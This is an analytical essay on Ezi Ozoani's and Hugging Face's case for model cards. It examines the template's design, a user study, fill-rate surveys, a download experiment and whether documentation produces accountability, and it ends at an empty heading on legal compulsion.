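# Ezi Ozoani's case for model documentation as accountability

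## What does Ozoani argue, and where?

Ezinwanne (Ezi) Ozoani is an engineer who works on the ethics of machine learning. At Hugging Face, a company that runs a public website for sharing AI models, she was first author of a guide to model cards. A model card is a structured document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model. It describes the model, its purpose, how the developer trained and tested it, and where it fails. In the guide and a handful of other texts, nearly all co-written, she argues that such documents support accountability, let people use models with some knowledge of their limits, and reduce harm.

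### Where model cards come from

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Developers at the time released trained models with little or no account of how well they worked, or for whom, and people discovered the faults only once the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The nine researchers contrasted the lack of documentation for models with the electronics industry, where a component comes with a datasheet describing how it performs under different test conditions. They wanted every released model to come with a similar document of one or two pages.

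They suggested nine sections, including intended uses, out-of-scope uses, data and ethical considerations. The core of the proposal was disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each relevant group or condition instead of as one average. An average can look good even when the model fails badly for a minority of the people it is applied to. One of their two worked examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. Results broken down by age and gender showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than any other group. The other example is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better, which is why the researchers wanted a new card with each release.

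Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers, companies deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to pursue remedies. They acknowledged that a card is only as useful and accurate as its creator is honest, and thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore wanted cards to be used alongside other measures, such as third-party audits. They also allowed companies to keep proprietary training methods and data private. Any attempt to use model cards for accountability has to start from these limits, because the party being held to account usually writes the card.

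### Why open release makes the card matter more

A company that offers a model only as an online service can watch how customers use it, refuse some of them, and correct or withdraw the model. The developer of an openly released model has far less control, because anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run them on their own machine. Apart from any terms a licence may set, the model card may be the developer's only remaining way to communicate with the people using the model.

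Much of this happens on the Hub, Hugging Face's website. The company's current documentation page, *Model Cards*, explains that a card there is the README file in a model's repository and should cover intended uses and limitations, including biases. The card is often the only place to look. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) points out that many popular models come from companies or enthusiasts who never published a paper about them. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* praises openness for spreading power among more people but concedes that it brings "less risk control". That is the company's position, and nothing ties it to Ozoani personally, but it describes the setting in which she worked.

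### The texts

The main one is Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which Ozoani wrote with Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell in 2022. Mitchell was also first author of the 2018 paper, so the Guidebook continues the original project from the inside and should not count as an independent endorsement of it. It has five parts:

- an updated model card template;
- an annotated version of the template, with directions for filling it in;
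- a tool for creating cards without programming, which also lets a team divide up the sections;
- a study of how people use model cards at Hugging Face;
- a landscape analysis and literature review of model documentation.

Hugging Face announced the package on 20 December 2022. The three authors did not say who wrote which part. The only visible trace of individual work is in the commit history of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* (2022), where the first two entries, dated 3 October 2022, are Ozoani's.

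Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* sorts sixteen tools, most of which have a reusable template, by what they document. Seven cover data. These include datasheets for datasets, which record why and how someone assembled a dataset, and data statements for language processing; both helped inspire the model card. Four tools, including the model card, cover models and methods. The remaining five cover whole systems, in which several models, datasets and ordinary software work together. Meta's system card for Instagram's feed ranking is an example.

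The authors admit that these groups overlap, but the sorting still matters in practice to their case. Most people use a model only as part of a product, and a card written for one model in that product cannot describe how the other parts affect its output. IBM's FactSheets, which document an AI service as its customers receive it, and Reward Reports, whose designers meant them to be updated as a system changes in use, both address something that a model card leaves out.

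The same analysis explains where the template's headings came from. The Hub held 101,041 models at the time, and the 200 most popular accounted for most downloads. The authors took the most downloaded language models that already had cards and grouped the cards' recurring sections by theme, using the card for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, as a guide. They also drafted cards for several dozen models and posted them on the Hub for public comment. The template is therefore largely a tidied version of the cards that better-documented language models already had. That probably made it easier to adopt, but it also made subjects that popular cards tended to skip less likely to get a heading, unless the authors added them from the research literature.

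Ozoani is also listed fourth among the eight authors on the study by Liang and colleagues, who examined 32,111 model cards on the Hub to see what developers had filled in. Three other people share first authorship, so although she put her name to the paper's argument, it would be a stretch to attribute it to her in particular.

The closest thing to a statement of her own is a talk at EuroSciPy, a conference on Python in science, on 17 August 2023. Only the abstract of *Model Documentation* (2023), which she subtitled "The Keystone towards Inclusivity and Accessibility", is publicly known, and it shows only what she planned to cover. Her next listed appearance is a twenty-minute panel on explainable AI on 29 April 2025. The organiser's speaker page, AI Accelerator Institute's *Ezi Ozoani*, gives the topic and a short biography, but neither shows her opinions.

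Ozoani co-wrote the Hugging Face blog post *AI Watermarking 101* (2024) with colleagues from the company. Watermarking means adding a pattern to AI-generated images, text or sound so that people or software can later recognise where they came from. The post doesn't discuss model cards, but it bears on the loss of control that follows open release. Ozoani and her co-authors write that if the code that calls the watermarking step is open, removing that step is trivial. If the detector is also public, a forger can keep editing a fake until it is no longer flagged. They describe ways to keep part of the system closed, and conclude that watermarking is useful but "not foolproof". Model cards have a similar limit, because anyone who downloads a model can ignore the card that comes with it.

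AI Council's professional profile *Ezi Ozoani* lists her as the current co-founder and chief technology officer of Aethon, where she leads work on financial systems that use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. It also lists her earlier work leading machine learning ethics and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) at Hugging Face. Her model card work therefore belongs to an earlier job, and there is no sign that she has restated or revised her case since.

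### Three claims, unevenly supported

Ozoani and her co-authors do not set out the whole argument in any one text. Readers have to piece it together from these texts, and some parts are better developed than others.

Ozoani's claim about accountability is her most ambitious and least supported. In *Model Documentation* she describes cards for models and datasets as a means of discussing ethical problems openly, "with the aim of inclusivity, fairness and accountability", but she does not explain in the abstract how a card would lead to accountability. The word also appears in Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, whose requested citation names Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell. An optional section of the template lists the people who wrote the card, to give them "recognition and accountability" for that work.

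This is a narrow sense of accountability. In the fuller sense, an identifiable party must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A list of names identifies only the card's writers, who may not have built the model or decided to release it. Neither text identifies who would judge their conduct. The Guidebook is more cautious on its opening page, where it calls model cards a "documentation and transparency framework" and doesn't mention accountability. Hugging Face's current documentation recommends cards for good reasons, but they are reasons of convenience: cards make models easier to find, reproduce and share.

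The claim about informed use is much clearer. Liang and colleagues argue in their introduction that users without full information on what a model does, where it fails and how it may be biased may make uninformed decisions, which can lead to misuse or unintended consequences. This reasoning is hard to fault. Someone who does not know that a model was trained only on English text may well apply it to Spanish. But Liang and colleagues offer the claim as a reason for doing the study, not as a finding. They also assume that the information would reach the person making the decision and change what they do.

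The third claim, that documentation reduces harm, depends mostly on the second. If better-informed people misuse models less, then documentation prevents some harm. Liang and colleagues add an argument from other industries: common documentation standards for AI could protect against harm, much as electronics and car making converged on shared technical specifications. The comparison is a little generous, because a manufacturer that ignores a specification may end up with a part that does not fit or that no customer will buy, while a model runs just as well with an empty card. Developers who follow the annotated template describe foreseeable harms, suggest mitigations, and tell users what not to do with the model. Such warnings can help well-meaning people avoid mistakes, but they can do very little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, and the developer cannot keep that person from using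 the model after an open release.

Ozoani's talk was for people who maintain open-source software, and her abstract is as much about their work as about AI. The other texts touch on this theme only lightly. She planned to review how open-source projects and AI ethics researchers each write documentation, identify the limitations of current open-source practice, and show how ordinary software documentation could include the parts of model documentation that deal with ethics and inclusion. She suggests that this would make the documentation richer and better include the community it represents. She does not list the limitations in the abstract.

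### One document for many readers

Inclusion also underlies the most distinctive idea in Hugging Face's Guidebook, that model cards have the potential to be "boundary objects". The term comes from the sociology of science. Here it means one document that people with different backgrounds and aims can all use, including developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by machine learning. If an engineer and a regulator read the same document, they can at least argue about the same facts, and a person harmed by a model can point to what its developer wrote.

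The authors concede that it is difficult to make one document serve so many purposes, and that it takes careful thought about who will read it and why. An engineer wants sample code and the training settings. A job applicant rejected by a model wants to know whether it makes more mistakes about people like them, and whom to contact. A card that answers both in detail will be long, and a short one will probably favour the needs of whoever wrote it, usually the engineer.

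In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, Ozoani and colleagues describe business analysts who keep separate pages on a company wiki, with only the information their side of the business needs. Several tools in the landscape analysis are also written for a particular audience rather than for everyone. Consumer labels for machine learning models are meant for lay people, and method cards are meant for engineers. The inventors of method cards complain that model cards describe a finished model without explaining how to build one properly. They compare model cards to the nutritional information for a cooked meal, when an engineer needs the recipe. The Guidebook presents itself as a "snapshot" and as one perspective among several, and it acknowledges that people in the field disagree about how documentation is supposed to lead to more responsible AI.

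## How is a model card meant to produce accountability and safer use?

Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell come closest to answering this question in their annotated template, where they say who should write each part of a model card and what that part should include.

### Who writes what

The annotated template from Hugging Face divides the work among three roles. The developer, who writes the code and runs the training, fills in the training procedure and technical specifications and supplies the test results. The "sociotechnic", who may be a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate, is skilled at analysing how technology and society affect each other over the long term. This person writes about bias and risks and helps list the uses the model is unsuited to. The project organizer, who understands the model's overall scope, fills in the basic details and intended uses and answers questions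 about updates. Ideally, all three decide together what the tests should measure.

The division of roles makes sense because a developer working alone may not consider how a model treats speakers of a minority dialect, and a lawyer can't describe how the training data were cleaned. But one person may hold several roles, and a hobbyist who uploads a model will usually hold all three. Unless the card's authors give their professions, a reader can't tell whether anyone with a sociotechnic's skills took part.

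### What goes into the card

The section on uses has three parts. Direct use means running the model without training it further or building it into other software. Downstream use covers a model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) or built into a larger application. Out-of-scope use covers foreseeable misuse and anything else users should not do with the model. Only the downstream part is optional, which is odd because most people encounter a model inside somebody else's product.

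Hugging Face also defines three terms that developers often run together:

- A bias is a stereotype, or a difference in performance that disadvantages some part of the population.
- A risk is a socially relevant problem that the model might cause.
- A limitation is a likely failure that users can address by following the card's recommendations.

A speech recogniser that mishears Scottish speakers more often than other speakers has a bias. The chance that an employer will use it to screen out Scottish applicants is a risk. Its failure in noisy rooms would be a limitation, and the recommendation might be to use a better microphone. The definitions are useful but leave gaps. Under them, a failure with no known remedy is not quite a limitation. Hugging Face also defines misuse as use "in a way it will not work for", which doesn't cover fraud committed with a voice-cloning model that works well.

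For the evaluation section, the developer names the factors likely to influence the model's behaviour, chooses metrics, and then reports results for each factor. This is the disaggregated evaluation described in the 2018 proposal. The choice of fairness metric should depend on which errors would cause the most trouble in use. Hugging Face concedes in the same instructions that developers mostly use this section to report average scores on standard tests.

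The card has separate lines for who built the model, who funded it and who put it online. A contact for questions and corrections is required, while the list of card authors is optional. Developers often leave out the contact, as well as results for combinations of groups, such as older women. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, examined 48 long cards for popular models and found that 27 had no contact and 44 had no results for such combinations.

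### What has changed since 2022

Hugging Face has revised the template, so not all of this is the work of Ozoani and her co-authors. The main headings are theirs. Hugging Face's file list for the writing tool that Ozoani began uploading in October 2022 shows a form page for each heading, including uses, "Limits and Risks", evaluation, authors and contact. BOINC AI, a separate platform, copied an undated earlier version of the annotated template into its documentation. That version already has the three roles, the three kinds of use and the advice to disaggregate results. It lacks the definitions of bias, risk and limitation, the explanation of misuse, the line for funders and the societal impact assessment, so these were probably added later.

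The societal impact assessment is an optional free-text field in which developers describe how they tested for harms such as danger to children, nonconsensual intimate images, loss of privacy and violence. Hugging Face later changed the suggested questions, as hub-docs' *Update model-card-annotated.md* records. The earlier questions were about whether a model could do something harmful, and the new ones are about whether anyone had evaluated the risk. The contributor reasoned that most image models capable of partial nudity can produce something that qualifies as an intimate image, but that the real concern depends on how easily they do so and how realistic the result looks. The change is fair to developers, but it also lets them answer the suggested question on intimate images with a bare yes and leave out the result.

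### A worked example

In an invented case, a developer releases a filter that flags abusive messages between pupils and tests it on 1,000 messages in two languages.

| Test messages | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |
| English | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Spanish | 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% |

A developer who reports only the average publishes just the first row. A school reading it would expect about one mistake in every twelve messages. But if half of its pupils' messages are in Spanish, and the filter is as accurate in each language as it was in the test, the school will get 80% accuracy, or one mistake in five. The school can't work this out from the average, which reflects a very different mix of languages.

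With all three rows, the school can do the sum. It can also see that the Spanish figure comes from only 100 messages, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 56% to 74%. It still does not know how often the filter flags innocent messages, which gets Spanish-speaking pupils into trouble, or how often it misses abusive ones, which leaves them unprotected. The developer would have to report the two kinds of error separately.

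The breakdown also changes what the school can hold the developer to. If the card gives only the average and the school complains that accuracy in use is 80%, the developer can truthfully reply that the filter scored 92% on the test set and that the card contains no claim about Spanish. If the card gives 65% for Spanish and the school measures 40% on similar messages, the school has a specific published figure to challenge. But if the school measures 65%, the developer told the truth, and much of the responsibility moves to the school, which bought the filter after a clear warning. Disaggregated results therefore protect an honest developer as well as the buyer. A pupil whose messages the filter wrongly flags gains nothing from either version of the card unless someone at the school shows it to them.

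### The links a card cannot supply

The claim about informed use holds only if the developer discovers the weakness in Spanish and discloses it accurately. Someone at the school must then read the card, see that the weakness matters there, and choose or configure the filter differently. A template provides a heading and a prompt for the disclosure, but it cannot ensure that the disclosure is accurate. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* confirms that developers may publish a model without a card. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the company does not check a card's content or structure at publication. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) therefore advises software developers to assess a model's risks themselves instead of relying on the card alone. It leaves to future research whether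 the documented risks match what the models do.

Even a well-informed and well-meaning reader needs a better option for a model card to reduce harm. A school that rejects the filter and installs a worse one has not protected anybody. Model cards can also reduce harm without depending on readers. Bhat and colleagues describe their original aim as getting developers to think about ethical questions while they are still building the model. A developer who has to fill in a row for Spanish may run the test, see 65% and collect more Spanish examples before release. But this works only if the developer starts the card early and does the testing.

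Accountability depends the most on things outside the card. A good card gives a name and a claim specific enough to check, but someone must also have the power to check the claim and impose a consequence. Even the name can mislead. Bhat and colleagues found that Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 Hub cards in their sample on behalf of the models' creators. The Hub allows some public checking. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, anyone can submit a model's results on supported benchmarks, and the scores appear on the model's page with a "community" badge. A developer may lose users because of a poor score. But the school's own Spanish test is not a supported benchmark, and the school can only complain unless a contract or a law supports it.

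### What eight users told the authors

Ozoani and her co-authors asked people how they read and write model cards. Hugging Face's account of the user study lists eight respondents: two machine learning engineers, a technology and regulatory lawyer, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a research intern, and one person who was both a policy manager and an AI researcher.

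Respondents commented on three formats. They found the existing card for DistilGPT2, a small language model, concise, complete and readable. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani overwhelming, although a few really liked it. Rajani had earlier worked on the idea with Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), partly to help analysts without formal training in machine learning. Several respondents also found Ozoani's semi-interactive version overwhelming, though generally less so than Rajani's.

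The respondents then ranked the card's sections. "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second in both the order they would read the sections and the order they would write them, and it was the hardest to write. The reading result is weaker than it looks, because respondents mostly followed the order in which the survey listed the sections. Asked an open question about what people need to know, three respondents mentioned the model's task, two its training and two how to run it. Bias and limitations also came up, but they were not the most common answer.

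In Hugging Face's *Appendix*, one respondent complained about empty cards and missing licences, which customers need and generally don't have. Others found cards too technical and dense, too short, or too long. One pointed out that good cards take a long time to write and that it is hard to test whether they are up to date.

Eight people are enough to reveal problems worth fixing, but not to show how common they are. Even if three of eight people in a random sample gave the same answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under a tenth to about three quarters. This sample was not random, as Liang and colleagues call it an internal study. None of the listed participants took part as someone affected by a model's decisions. The researchers recorded what respondents said they would read, but did not test whether a card changed anyone's choice of model.

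### Suggested text for the hardest section

The authors made the writing tool suggest text for the section that people found hardest. They collected the limitations and bias sections from cards across the Hub, few of which had a separate section on risks. They then grouped the recurring passages by type of model, favouring those from frequently downloaded models, and put them into the tool as prompts. A user who doesn't specify a model type gets a default text. The user can edit the card and, according to Hugging Face, send it straight to the model's page.

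They give two reasons. People who have never written a card can produce one easily, and people who already write them are invited to add more. They also state that the prompts increased the number of cards, but give no figures. Schoelzel, in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, found that the share of repositories with a README file had stayed slightly below 90% since December 2020, with no sign of a jump. Cards did grow longer from about mid-2023, but Schoelzel leaves open whether the tool and the new template contributed.

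Ready-made text can fill the section without anyone examining the model. A warning that language models may reproduce stereotypes is true of nearly all of them. A beginner may benefit from reading it, but the school would not learn about the 65% from it. A filled section may be worse than an empty one if readers take it as evidence of testing. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in about 89% of the completed limitations sections among the 100 most popular cards. Across the Hub, only around three in ten completed sections discussed limitations of the data, and slightly fewer discussed those of the model. These figures don't show that the tool produced the disclaimers, but cards clearly did not lack general warnings.

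Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts developers to write model cards themselves. It shows the card's sections beside the developer's code, with a short description of each, links to good examples and a warning if any section is empty. In a laboratory study with 16 data scientists, three of the eight who used the tool added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, compared with none of the eight who worked without it. This result is only suggestive, because if the tool had no effect, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three would be in the group that used it. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies in the card, and nearly everyone in both groups fixed only one.

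Software can also test the specific model that a card describes. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, the automated account giskard-bot proposes a section based on a scan of the model and warns that the scan may produce false positives. Using a scan at least ties the text to the model's behaviour, provided the scan covers the right groups.

Hugging Face now also lets developers have a coding agent write the whole card. Toma and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which a language model wrote cards from the files and papers published with 48 models. A jury of other language models found no errors in 26 of the cards. Some of the errors in the rest were plausible statements the model had added to fill gaps in the sources. The jury compared the cards with the developers' files, not with the models' behaviour, so even a card it judged correct could omit a weakness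 the developer had never tested for.

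## Are model cards filled in, and do they change anything?

Liang and colleagues, including Ozoani, studied 32,111 model cards on the Hub as it stood on 1 October 2022, when 20,455 accounts had uploaded 74,970 models. Hugging Face announced the Guidebook eleven weeks later, so the study shows how developers wrote cards before the Guidebook and cannot measure its effect.

### The Hub in October 2022

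Fewer than half of the models had a card. Liang and colleagues put the share at 44.2% in their text, but 32,111 out of 74,970 models is 42.8%, the figure also given in one of their captions. The share depends heavily on what counts as a card. Schoelzel counted README files and found them in almost 90% of repositories over the same period. Liang and colleagues identified cards by their metadata, the structured block at the top of the file, so they probably missed README files without that block.

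Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but downloads on the Hub are concentrated in a few models. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most downloaded models now draw 49.6% of all downloads. If downloads were similarly concentrated in 2022, a few hundred models with cards could account for most of the 90.5%. The figure also doesn't show that cards attract users, because teams with popular models have more reason to write them.

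The fill rate, the share of cards in which a given section has any content, is a better measure of documentation than whether a model has a card at all. Liang and colleagues estimated it by searching the cards' headings and text for keywords.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
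| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote most about how they trained their models and much less about what other people would need to know before relying on a model. The most popular models had better cards, but about six in ten of those cards still had no limitations section.

A filled section may also contain little of use. Only 26.9% of the completed evaluation sections had sentences reporting results. The true share with results is probably higher, because developers often put scores in tables, which the researchers removed before analysing the text. The reported results tended to be averages over the whole test set, the practice that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards to correct. Warnings against particular misuses appeared in 8.1% of the completed sections on uses, and in 44.6% of those among the top 100.

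The imbalance was growing. After allowing for model type, Liang and colleagues estimated that the fill rate for training rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the rate for limitations fell by almost 0.3. They saw this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations, but a change in who was uploading could produce the same pattern. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers may have written many of the recent cards. Some training tools also generated part of the card automatically.

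### An experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 models from 2021 and 2022 that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads but had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One co-author, a Hugging Face employee the paper does not identify, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged just under 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

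For comparison, they randomly picked 92 similar models and left their cards alone. They recorded average weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after, scaling each model's figures to its own starting level so that the biggest models would not swamp the rest. Then they made a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect of the cards = change for models with new cards − change for models without them

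The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. The remainder is the effect of the cards, if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without them.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without, so there was no sign of an effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards, with a plausible range of about 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%, before subtracting any change in the comparison group.

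Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, inside the three-week window for both batches, and a holiday should have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. The batches may differ simply because they contained so few models. The second had only 16, so one or two that attracted attention for other reasons could have raised the average considerably. Liang and colleagues themselves call for larger randomised studies.

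Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence for Ozoani's claims, because a download does not show that anyone read the card. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that the Hub's download count can include automated calls from scripts and applications. A card can also work by reducing downloads, as it would if the school in the earlier example rejected the message filter because of its Spanish results. And if a better card brings more users to a flawed model, harm could increase. To test whether cards lead to informed use, researchers would have to observe which models people chose and what they did with them, with and without the card.

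Wu and colleagues confirm on a larger scale that documentation and popularity go together, but do not establish why. They compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the Hub in February 2026, leaving out small models, new models and those with few likes. Cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median length of 451 words, roughly twice that of cards for unpopular models, and contained more code examples and links to papers. The researchers did not fully control for the developer's reputation, and they make no causal claim. They also did not measure across the whole sample whether cards covered limitations. In a keyword check of 18 popular cards, they found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

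### What later counts add

Other researchers have since repeated the survey with different samples and stricter tests. In 2025, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues reported in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software) on 456,545 models that were ready for others to use in June 2024. They found information on evaluation for 15.9% of the models and on risks and limitations for 2.2%. Only about 0.1% had both, along with information on carbon emissions.

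Chakraborti and colleagues also discarded placeholder text, including a stock sentence saying that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model" but not naming any. Hugging Face's template has spread partly through some software libraries that automatically create a card from it and leave the sections for the developer to complete, which many never do.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) give a much more favourable picture in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They rated 100 Hub cards, chosen to cover a range of model types and sizes, and marked each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% bias and fairness, though often superficially. The cards were hard to compare because developers gave the usage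 section 97 different names.

The most recent count is in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's parts and documentation. The researchers used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in the limitations field for 16.7% of the models and the safety risks field for 9.8%.

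| Source | Data from | What the researchers counted | Share covering limitations, risks or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards, by keyword | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models, with or without a card, ignoring placeholders | 2.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 selected cards, rated by topic | about 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, by automatic extraction | 16.7% for limitations, 9.8% for safety risks |

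The studies used different samples and methods, so the last column doesn't show a collapse followed by a recovery. Liang and colleagues' 17.4% is a share of cards; as a share of all repositories it would be about 7.5%. Chakraborti and colleagues included models without cards, which lowers their figure, and removing placeholders lowers it further. Erfan and colleagues left out the least downloaded models, which tend to have the thinnest cards, but their tool could miss a limitation that a developer mentioned in passing. The 100 cards in the Atlas are too few and too deliberately chosen to represent the Hub.

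Even the share of models with any card shows no clear trend. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports 67.04% in a much larger collection, where the median card is 238 words long. That share is well above the 42.8% of 2022 but well below Schoelzel's figure. These counts can't isolate the Guidebook's effect, because the Hub grew from about 75,000 models to nearly three million and its users changed with it.

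Across studies with different methods, developers document technical and administrative facts more often than risks. In the 2026 count, they listed a licence for 73% of the models and named a dataset for 39%, but described limitations and safety risks for far fewer. Among 7,092 models with public training data, Chakraborti and colleagues found that medical and financial models, whose mistakes can do serious harm, were no more likely than others to come with information on risks.

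### Are the cards for show?

Performative documentation signals responsibility without informing decisions or exposing anyone to consequences. Some of the evidence fits this description, but for most of the Hub the problem looks more like neglect. Developers who leave the risk section blank aren't claiming to have assessed any risks, and many have few users to impress, since about half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total, according to Hugging Face.

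The charge fits popular models better. The disclaimers so common in the limitations sections of the top 100 cards appeared in only 11.6% of the completed sections across the Hub. Some disclaimers are useful, such as a warning to hospitals that a model is not a diagnostic tool. Others assign responsibility for reducing the model's risks to the companies that build on it, which protects the developer more than anyone else. Liang and colleagues do not report how many were of each kind. But they found that more than half of the completed sections in the top 100 discussed limitations of the data, and a similar share discussed limitations of the model, so at least some of these developers were doing more than protecting themselves.

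The sections on environmental impact look more like a formality. Of the 639 in the 2022 survey, 542 matched text generated by Hugging Face's automatic training tools, so most of the developers had probably not written any of it. But the tools also supplied an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, which most handwritten cards lacked. Liang and colleagues welcome this automatic reporting. It can give readers an honest measurement without any thought from the developer, so it does little to prompt reflection.

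Competition seems to discourage developers from disclosing risks. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 789 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard that ranked models only by their test scores. The odds that a model's card covered risks fell by about half with each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Only around 70 of the models had such information, so the estimate rests on few cases, but it suggests that high scores bring attention whether or not the developer mentions risks. In the wider set of 7,092 models, though, those with an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of covering risks as those without one.

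Model cards also lack the peer review that scientific papers go through, as Liang and colleagues point out, so no referee sends one back for playing down a model's weaknesses.

### Disclosure without power

Even a truthful card may change nothing if the people who write or read it cannot act on it. Winecoff and Bogen, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation, describe this problem inside companies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024). They write that staff may recognise and record an ethical problem but have little influence over the product or its deadlines. In one ethnographic study they discuss, staff understood that racial identity is complex, but their organisation still sorted people into fixed, non-overlapping categories. Business demands largely determined what the documentation looked like.

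Mamirov and colleagues similarly argue that users have no practical way to check whether documentation is complete or accurate, and that regulators lack tools for auditing it on a large scale, so developers face little accountability for what they leave out. They conclude that transparency cannot depend on voluntary adoption alone. Their argument directly challenges any claim that publishing a card is itself accountability.

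They propose public scoring as a remedy, and built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on how complete it is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Journalists and customers could use the scores to embarrass developers who disclose little. But the system checks whether a disclosure is present and detailed, not whether it is true. They admit that developers might write for the score, and hope to limit this by demanding specifics and comparing developers over time. A developer could still score well by describing a badly designed test in detail.

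### What the evidence supports

Defenders of documentation mainly reply that writing a card can make developers think about problems they would otherwise miss, and that a card gives auditors somewhere to start. Winecoff and Bogen examined both ideas in a review of 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They concluded that direct evidence linking documentation to better governance is "limited".

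For 26 of the 37 frameworks, the only test was filling in the form for an example, which shows that the form is usable but not that it helps. The review's evidence overlaps with the studies already discussed, since it includes those by Liang and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance instead of sampling systematically, so counting studies for and against would mean little. Readers can still use the review to compare four claimed benefits of documentation.

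Reflection has the best experimental support, but the effect is modest. In one study, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. People without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. The documentation seems to have worked as a reminder, and a colleague asking the right question might have worked as well. The participants were also reading about data, not writing a model card. Shen and colleagues had more encouraging results when they involved Wikipedia communities in documenting a model and discussing its trade-offs. This led to better-informed decisions about the model's design, but it demands much more than filling in a template.

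The evidence on whether model documentation informs readers is mixed. Documentation can help specialists, but in one study many non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from it. A participant in the same study said of hard-to-find information, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds." This is a problem for the Guidebook's aim of serving many kinds of reader with one document. Interactive documents improved understanding in several studies, but they can overwhelm readers, a complaint some of Hugging Face's own respondents had made.

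Documentation can also help teams work together. Practitioners often skim a document and then meet to ask about the rest, so it does not need to answer everything. This benefit mostly disappears with open release, because someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually cannot arrange a meeting and has to rely on what the developer wrote.

The argument that model cards help auditors rests more on reasoning than on measured results, but the reasoning is good. An auditor can test a model's accuracy without a card, but cannot learn from the model alone why the developer chose certain data, which risks the team considered, or what it decided not to fix. Winecoff and Bogen note that this information is hard to reconstruct later because people forget it. Software also cannot easily generate it. Even when a section is missing, the auditor learns where to start asking questions.

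Developers need a reason to write the difficult parts of a model card carefully. The practitioners in the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed thought documentation counted less towards promotion than product work. Under time pressure, some copied text from documents about other systems or left questions unanswered. Their organisations typically prioritised documentation only when a client asked for it or a regulation required it.

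## Does the law now require what Ozoani argued for?

The law does not require a full, public model card for most models on the Hub, although the European Union and California have both passed laws on AI documentation. Hugging Face recommends model cards without requiring them, and developers often leave out the sections on weaknesses. A legal duty could give them a reason to write those sections.

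### The case for compulsion

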